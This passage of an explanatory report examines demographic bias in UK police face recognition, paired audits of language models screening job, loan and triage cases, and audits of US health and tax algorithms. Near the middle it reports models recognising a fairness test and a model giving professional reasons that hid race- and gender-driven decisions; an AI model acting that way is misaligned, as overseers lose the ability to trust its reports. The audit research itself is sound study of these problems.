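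The Security Industry Association argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that demographic differences in widely used algorithms are not affecting high-risk uses in the United States, partly because a human analyst reviews the results. This may be true, but NIST's tests of algorithms cannot confirm it because they do not include the analyst's review.

### The test of the British police software

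British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database roughly 25,000 times a month. They use version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of this software by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies. NPL placed one portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in the Asian, Black and white groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in this database and 3,914 with the volunteer's portrait removed.

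With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The last four columns convert the false positive rates into the number of searches per 10,000 that would return at least one wrong person when the person searched for is not in the database.

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
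| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

The widely reported false positive rates of 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5% apply at a threshold of 0.80. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a hit rate of over 99% "at the operational setting used by police" but does not state the setting. In NPL's test, the hit rate was at least 99% at every threshold of 0.80 or below, and with no threshold. The Home Office's hit rate therefore does not establish that police use 0.80, and the false positive rates in police searches may differ from those reported. If police use 0.70, about half of searches for Black people who are not in the database would return someone else.

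At a threshold of 0.80, women accounted for nearly all of the false positives among Black people. The false positive rate was 990 in 10,000 for Black women and 40 in 10,000 for Black men, while the rates for Asian men and women did not differ significantly. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (520 in 10,000) than for those aged 42 and over (10 in 10,000).

Chance cannot plausibly explain the racial gap, but its size is uncertain. The false positive rate for white volunteers has a standard error as large as the estimate, which suggests that it comes from a single volunteer. Any claim that Black people face "137 times" the white rate is therefore unreliable. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for Black people is between about 260 and 840 in 10,000.

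Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the hit rate fell unevenly, to 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to the person in the footage but may harm the victim of the crime. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs. The hit rate is 1.6 percentage points lower than at 0.80, but false positives for Black women fall from 990 to 120. NPL found that the remaining differences in false positives at 0.85 were not statistically significant.

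Other software did better with the same volunteers. In 2023 NPL tested an NEC product for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The Metropolitan Police's summary, reposted by Civile.it, reports no demographic variation in retrospective searches. The gap in the later test is therefore a weakness of Cognitec's version 5.5, and an agency can fix it by changing software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that several upgrades since then had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version is 5.9.

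### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that NPL shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to describe what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

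The forces complained that after the change a once effective tactic gave little benefit, and the council's documents recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police treat a match as a lead to investigate, so a wrong candidate does little harm if an officer rejects it, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved. In 2025 the police inspectorate also told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

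Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, criticised the lack of safeguards. In *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, Quinn reports the APCC's view that if the software had harmed nobody so far, this was "more by luck than design". The absence of reported arrests is weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings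 with the Home Office.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. If police images behaved like NPL's and the higher threshold was 0.90, the hit rate would be 92%, with no false positives. A match in 14% of searches would then mean that about 15% of the people police were looking for were in the database. At the old setting, correct matches could account for at most 15 of the 56 percentage points. At least 41 points would be searches that returned only the wrong people, so most of the lost leads would have been false.

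However, the assumptions favor the critics. A blurred CCTV image lowers the score of a correct match too, so the higher threshold probably discarded some genuine suspects. The police could have measured this by following up a sample of the candidates that the new setting removed.

The threshold now in use remains secret. According to inspectorate figures reported by CaraComp, police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If that percentage is comparable with the one from before the 2024 change, the software was returning possible matches even more often than it did then.

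### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a planned national matching service. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports NPL's test of it on the same images. Pairs of images of the same person scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and pairs of different people scored at most 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

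Gaps appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the hit rate was 90% for Black women and 96% for white men. The good result therefore depends on the police choosing a suitable threshold. Blurred images could also make the scores of correct and incorrect pairs overlap.

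Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Even if none of them were wrongly matched, the true share of wrongly matched people among Black women generally could still be as high as 5%.

A setting that is safe on one system may not be safe on another. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, campaigners noticed that Essex Police had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep errors equal across groups. The figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, but Essex was using Corsight's software.

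In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test Idemia's algorithm in police work early the next year. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected the algorithm to be operational in 2026, but it is unclear whether it was by late that year. In November, police inspectors still found that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that Cognitec's software was still in use during the inspection.

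### From the laboratory to police work

NPL's photographs were mostly good. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook most of the blurred ones. Police often have only a dark or distorted frame from a security camera, and POST notes that face recognition is worse at identifying people from such images. The inspectors found that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

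The police database is also about 100 times the size of NPL's and has a different mix of people. If its photographs have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures NPL cites, it holds roughly 190,000 pictures of Black women, about six times as many as the test database, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False matches usually resemble the person in the search, so white men's false positive rate might rise most in real use. Both the rates in the table and the ratios between them could therefore be wrong for the police database.

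Who the police search for may affect who is wrongly matched even more than the software does. NPL calculated who would wrongly be ranked first, at a threshold of 0.70, when the person sought was not in the database. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of these wrong candidates. When NPL weighted the searches to match arrests, their share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. Black women were still heavily over-represented, since they made up about 1% of those arrests, compared with 69% for white men.

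Bias can enter when officers choose whom to scan, before any software runs. South Wales Police use a phone app to check people's faces against custody photographs and other databases. In 2025, 24% of the people they chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and 7% of its population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). There were only 271 scans, and we can't tell from the figures whether officers had good reasons for them. But even if an algorithm had the same error rates for every group, it would produce more wrong matches per head for the group that officers scan more often.

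NPL also did not test what officers do with the candidate list. The Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match, and that police always look for other evidence before acting. If both reviewers rejected every wrong face, the gap in false positives would take up police time but harm nobody. However, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. POST links the software to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

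## Controlled tests of language models used to judge people

Researchers can check a face recognition system against the known identity of each face, but nobody knows for certain which applicants deserve an interview. Researchers who test language models therefore usually run paired tests, in which they submit two versions of the same application with different applicant identities and compare the answers. Their results conflict. In tests of who gets an interview, most recent models show a small preference for Black and female applicants or no reliable preference at all. Researchers have also found models that refused more loans in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, or rated women's emergencies as less urgent than men's. Models from 2023 and earlier convicted imaginary defendants more often when they wrote in African American English.

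### Judging people by prompt

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of general text, much of it copied from the web. The model will answer almost any question in its prompt, the written instruction it receives, whereas the fraud model in the first section could score only benefit claims because it had learned from them. An employer can therefore ask a language model to pick applicants without collecting any records of past hiring.

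The source of an error is harder to find in a language model than in a model trained on labelled data. If developers suspect bias in the latter, they can check what its labels, such as arrests, measure. A language model has no label for "good applicant" and relies on associations it learned from text. Developers then train most language models further on people's ratings of their answers, which discourages openly prejudiced answers. A model may describe a group favourably and still make less favourable decisions about its members, so testers learn little by asking for its opinion of the group.

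### One résumé, two names

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on fictitious résumés they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used language models in place of employers. For an office coordinator job, for example, a model might read a profile with a degree, two earlier jobs and a distinctively White name, then answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. In a separate request, it would read the same profile with a distinctively Black name. The researchers built four such pairs for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs per model.

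GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave the same answer to both versions in 22,628 pairs. It said yes only to the White name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. The effect of the name on the interview rate is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide 698 each way, give or take about 19. An excess of 255 is far too large to be chance. The effect is also close to the one Kline, Rose and Walters found in people's decisions. They sent employers over 83,000 fictitious applications, and employers were 2.1 points less likely to get in touch when the applicant's name was distinctively Black.

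### Résumé audits that disagree

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the fourteen models that favoured White names. Of the thirteen released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' further training first overcorrected the bias towards White names and then moved the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with a gap in favour of White names of +2.1 points in 2023, −0.6 in 2024 and about zero in 2026. The explanation is plausible, but only one of the models tested was released before 2024.

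Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. With short, artificial prompts, the models they tested treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Every prompt behind these figures told the model not to discriminate, so that instruction may be part of the cause.

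Women did worse than men when models estimated pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated an average of $899 more for men. However, the versions differed in wording as well as names. The men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", because people often describe candidates that way. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the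 gap. Some of the models, including GPT-3.5, are now old, so the result needs repeating on current ones.

The most careful test of recent models found almost no evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. About two of these would be expected to look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, on a base of 56%, and the data are consistent with anything from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale.

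A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. The hiring results rule out penalties as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the loan and triage rankings are too imprecise to rule them out.

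### Dialect

Dialect, like a name, can reveal something about who wrote a text. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested its effect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), using prompts that never mentioned race. They took tweets in African American English and matched many of them with versions in standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various next words.

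*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint, reports how language models judged speakers of African American English. The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant", although its top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the researchers asked it directly about African Americans. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in the dialect and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with texts in the dialect and 22.8% of cases with texts in standard English.

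The preprint also compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. After this training, the words the model openly linked to African Americans were more favourable, rising from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the words it linked to the dialect barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0.

These percentages do not predict verdicts, because no court would decide a murder case on a tweet. They also come from old models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4, and applying them to current models would require repeating the trials. There is reason to expect that some of the problem remains. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found African American English in between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during further training, often give lower scores to texts in the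 dialect.

### Emergency patients and pain

Triage staff in an emergency department give each patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records from a Boston hospital to build 9,346 pairs of cases, changing the patient's gender and first name between the two versions. Five language models gave the two versions different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

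A model can change its answers often without disadvantaging women, because the changes may go both ways. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate of changed answers, but its changes were nearly balanced and slightly worse for men. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-triaged the woman 2.15 times as often as the man, so in about 68% of the pairs where one of them was under-triaged, it was the woman. Gemini-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.34, and the other two models were close to even.

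Young and Matthews nonetheless found that DeepSeek's ratings were almost equally well calibrated for men and women when compared with hospital admissions. A hospital that checked only calibration, the standard that COMPAS's defenders relied on, would have missed the bias. Changing the stated gender alone produced the bias in DeepSeek, while in Gemini it appeared only when the name changed too.

In a second study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for bias in pain treatment, where Black patients in America have long received less medication than White patients. They gave 17 models the same cases under eight combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction, and all six favoured Black patients, by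 less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point pain scale or by about ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

Because language models generate text partly at random, this study also measured how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was repeated. Changing the patient's identity typically altered the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. Without this comparison, an auditor could easily mistake the randomness for bias. The differences between models were much larger. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

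*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-4o on 2,280 triage scenarios and found differences by sex that were larger in some racial groups. Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient identities. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients. They also sent Black and homeless patients to urgent care more often, so the bias in this test meant extra and possibly unnecessary treatment.

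### Loans and neighbourhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested neighborhood as a proxy for race. They took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a second version of each, moving the home to a mostly White area of the same city with a similar average income. The borrower's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications when the home was moved to a White area.

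Llama-3.1-8B also showed the strongest preference for Black names in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues. That result is a badly misleading guide to how the model treats minority applicants for loans.

The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which made the proxy unusually easy to use. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. All four models were small and are now dated. The five newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no significant difference in lending, but that test used names instead of neighbourhoods, so it is unclear whether the newer models or the different signal explains the better result.

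### Why the results clash

A name carries information about class, education and nationality as well as race, and some names have oddities unrelated to any group. In the pain study, Young and Matthews found that one of the two names they had used for White men explained why one model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. A model may also miss the racial signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify race from complete profiles. The models recognised Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab profiles almost every time but White ones in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

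The form of the answer also affects how much bias a test appears to find. Suppose a model would score two identical applicants 6.01 and 6.00 if it could use decimals. It would give both a 6 if asked for whole numbers, but if forced to rank them it would put the same one first every time, making a trivial difference look like a firm preference. The study of charitable aid, the nearest of these tests to a decision about welfare, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. In their rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

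Small changes to a prompt can also remove a gap or bring it back. When Karvonen and Marks asked models to reason before answering, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. The gap returned when they also told the models that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under four names and later asked what the request had been for. The models ranked all four applicants equal every time, and in 89% of their answers they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The ties may reflect the identical content rather than an effort to pass the test, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% of answers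 mentioned a test, and the models still showed no significant racial difference.

### Stated reasons

An employer may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Each explanation gave an acceptable professional reason, so a manager who saw only one version of the résumé would have had no cause to object.

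In some models, the researchers could test the cause more directly by finding the pattern of internal activity that differed between Black and White candidates, or between men and women, and holding it at a neutral value. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the models had been using race and gender even though their explanations didn't mention them.

A model can also explain similar decisions unequally. Agarwal and colleagues found that Mistral-7B refused mortgage applications from minority and White areas at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area. Refused borrowers use those reasons to decide what to fix before applying again, so a longer list can create extra work or discourage them from reapplying.

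### Models that prefer their own writing

Job applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to read those résumés. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common, then asked the models to choose between versions. Most models favored their own text over the human original, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

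In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o's generation, with eleven writing cover letters and nine judging them. The judges largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and some also favoured their own letters. When the judges could also see the applicant's CV, the largest average advantage shrank by about three-quarters. In the worst combination, roughly two of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

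This kind of bias does not follow race or sex directly, but it may disadvantage applicants who cannot pay for a better language model, because the judges consistently marked down letters from two small models that people can run free on their own computers. Applicants' opinions can also affect how they are ranked. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most models ranked candidates who expressed professional scepticism about AI below otherwise identical ones who did not.

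### From a test to an employer's decisions

A paired test shows how one model responds to one prompt. An employer's system adds its own instructions, job descriptions and threshold, and any recruiter involved may not follow its recommendation. Outsiders can rarely see these details. Technical settings that seem unimportant can also affect the results. When Young and Matthews ran the same model, Gemma 3 12B, through a different service at higher numerical precision, the share of high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. The gaps between groups did not change, and the model's pain ratings barely changed.

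The size of a gap in a test is also a poor guide to how many people it affects. GPT-3.5's 2.12-point gap would mean about 2,100 fewer interviews per 100,000 Black applicants if a company used the model exactly as the researchers did. A company that used it only to correct spelling would cause none of this harm.

A paired test also cannot find every kind of bias, because it keeps the qualifications identical. Suppose a model marks down any applicant with a two-year gap in employment. It would treat John and Joan equally in every pair but still reject more women, since more women take time off to raise children. To detect this bias, an auditor needs the records of real applicants, including who had gaps, whom the model rejected and how well such applicants performed once hired.

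## Analyses of records from health, tax, welfare and employment systems

Auditors need a system's records to find out how it treats real people. Agencies and companies rarely release these records, but researchers have obtained them in a few cases. In American health care, a widely used score understated how ill Black patients were because it predicted their medical costs rather than their health. The US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, in large part because of the kind of error on tax returns it chose to pursue. Records from an employment agency in Barcelona and from benefit offices in Rotterdam and Britain also show gaps between groups, but the causes of these gaps are much less clear.

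Even in health care, such research is scarce. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a US evidence review, found 58 relevant studies among 11,500 citations. Only 17 examined how an algorithm affected racial or ethnic disparities, and the rest tested ways to reduce them.

### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scoring tools to choose patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on one tool's scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' insurance claims and medical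 records. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Earlier clinical research links a difference in diabetes readings of this size to a difference of about 30% in death rates.

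The tool did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But hospitals spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the money for Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients.

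To test whether the label was responsible, they trained three models on the same hospital's data and changed only the outcome to predict.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

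Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group. The patients in that group also accounted for about a quarter less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. Cost was therefore a defensible label, although evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower total spending.

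A developer who has no better label can still choose which inputs to use. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their rule to this kind of programme. The rule excludes any input that predicts higher spending but, among otherwise similar patients, better health.

In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, an increase that news reports and later papers often present as the effect of correcting the bias. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so a hospital that changed its label should not expect an increase that large.

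The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was predictable, because the test counted illness and the new label included it. Nobody had yet shown that the change made patients healthier.

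The hospital's doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with the same score, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

The study may understate the gap in illness if Black patients see doctors less, because a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it. The researchers assumed, as hospitals do, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but some of them may be too ill for extra appointments to help.

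More accurate predictions of cost would not solve the problem. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes Franklin, a new model for the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Franklin predicted costs far better than the existing model. It placed 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the existing model, and 16.0% actually had costs in the lowest tenth. For Hispanic beneficiaries, the predicted share rose from 12.2% to 22.9%. These figures do not measure how ill the people were. But if some of them had low costs because they struggled to get care, a programme that used Franklin's predictions to find the neediest patients would overlook more of them than one that used the existing model.

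### Tax audits and missing data on race

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Their data included about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

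An example shows the difficulty with such probabilities. Suppose the agency audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. In one neighbourhood each person has an 80% chance of being Black, and in another of the same size the chance is 20%. The neighbourhoods' audit rates will be 2.6% and 1.4%. If researchers weight each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, they get audit rates of 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others. The gap of 0.72 points is much too small, because each average includes many people from the other group. If they instead fit a line to the two neighbourhoods, its slope is

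(2.6 − 1.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2 percentage points

A fitted line would overstate the racial gap in audit rates if living in a mostly Black neighbourhood raised everyone's chance of an audit. Elzayn and colleagues used this method and another, and showed that, under certain conditions, the true gap lies between the two results. They checked these conditions against North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race.

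The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimated gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, larger than the average audit rate of 0.54%.

Most of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the pay of workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But the gap also exists among claimants: the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of others, even by the method that gives the smaller gap. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), Black taxpayers filed 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of the audits of claimants. Among single men with dependents, the IRS audited 7.73% of Black claimants and 3.46% of others.

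The share of the overall disparity that comes from unequal audits among claimants is less certain. Elzayn and colleagues' preferred calculation gives about 70%, but equally valid ways of dividing up the disparity give figures from 32% to 83%.

### The kind of error the IRS looked for

Software selects nearly all EITC audits without using race, so the IRS probably did not treat identical returns differently. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the researchers found that among claimants who underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

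They could make this comparison because the IRS also audits some taxpayers at random. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns that the agency chose, which is the selective labels problem again. Nearly 72,000 random audits provided evidence about the other returns. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate different selection rules while keeping the number of audits fixed. Some rules used predictions, and others assumed that the IRS knew each error in advance.

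| What the IRS looks for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not compared |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

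The IRS's main program for auditing EITC claimants targeted wrongly claimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. In the simulation, targeting these credits produced nearly the same disparity as the real audits. If the IRS had pursued all underreported tax instead, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others and found more money.

The disparity reverses because the groups tend to make different errors. Random audits found a wrongly claimed child or other dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers think the credit's rules may contribute, since a person who supports an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim for that child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately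 not Black.

Prediction errors widened the gap further. The audit rate for Black claimants was higher when audits were based on predicted credit errors than when they were based on known ones. The IRS checks family relationships against birth records. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, so an eligible Black father was less likely to have a record that confirmed his claim. When the researchers removed from their own model six features that were unevenly distributed by race, it found about as many wrongly claimed credits with a smaller disparity.

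A tax agency also has to choose whether to look for any error or for large ones. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. An agency that wants few fruitless audits will pick the first, while one that wants the most money will pick the second, because its expected error is $8,000 instead of $1,350.

The first version of the study, by Elzayn and colleagues (2023), listed the wish to avoid audits that find nothing as one cause of the disparity. Stanford HAI reported that a model designed to detect any underreporting of at least $100 would select more Black taxpayers for audit, while one designed to detect large amounts would select more non-Black taxpayers. The 2024 version found that looking for any error increased the disparity when the target was all underreported tax, but reduced it when the target was wrongly claimed credits.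 Because the IRS was pursuing wrongly claimed credits, Elzayn and colleagues concluded that a preference for likely but small errors did not explain the disparity they had observed.

The IRS had a financial reason for its approach. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370. Other EITC returns cost $23 to audit because the agency can check a claimed child by post. Targeting all underreported tax would have raised the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold. The extra tax found would have more than covered this, but an agency with a fixed staff would have to carry out fewer audits.

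### What the IRS changed

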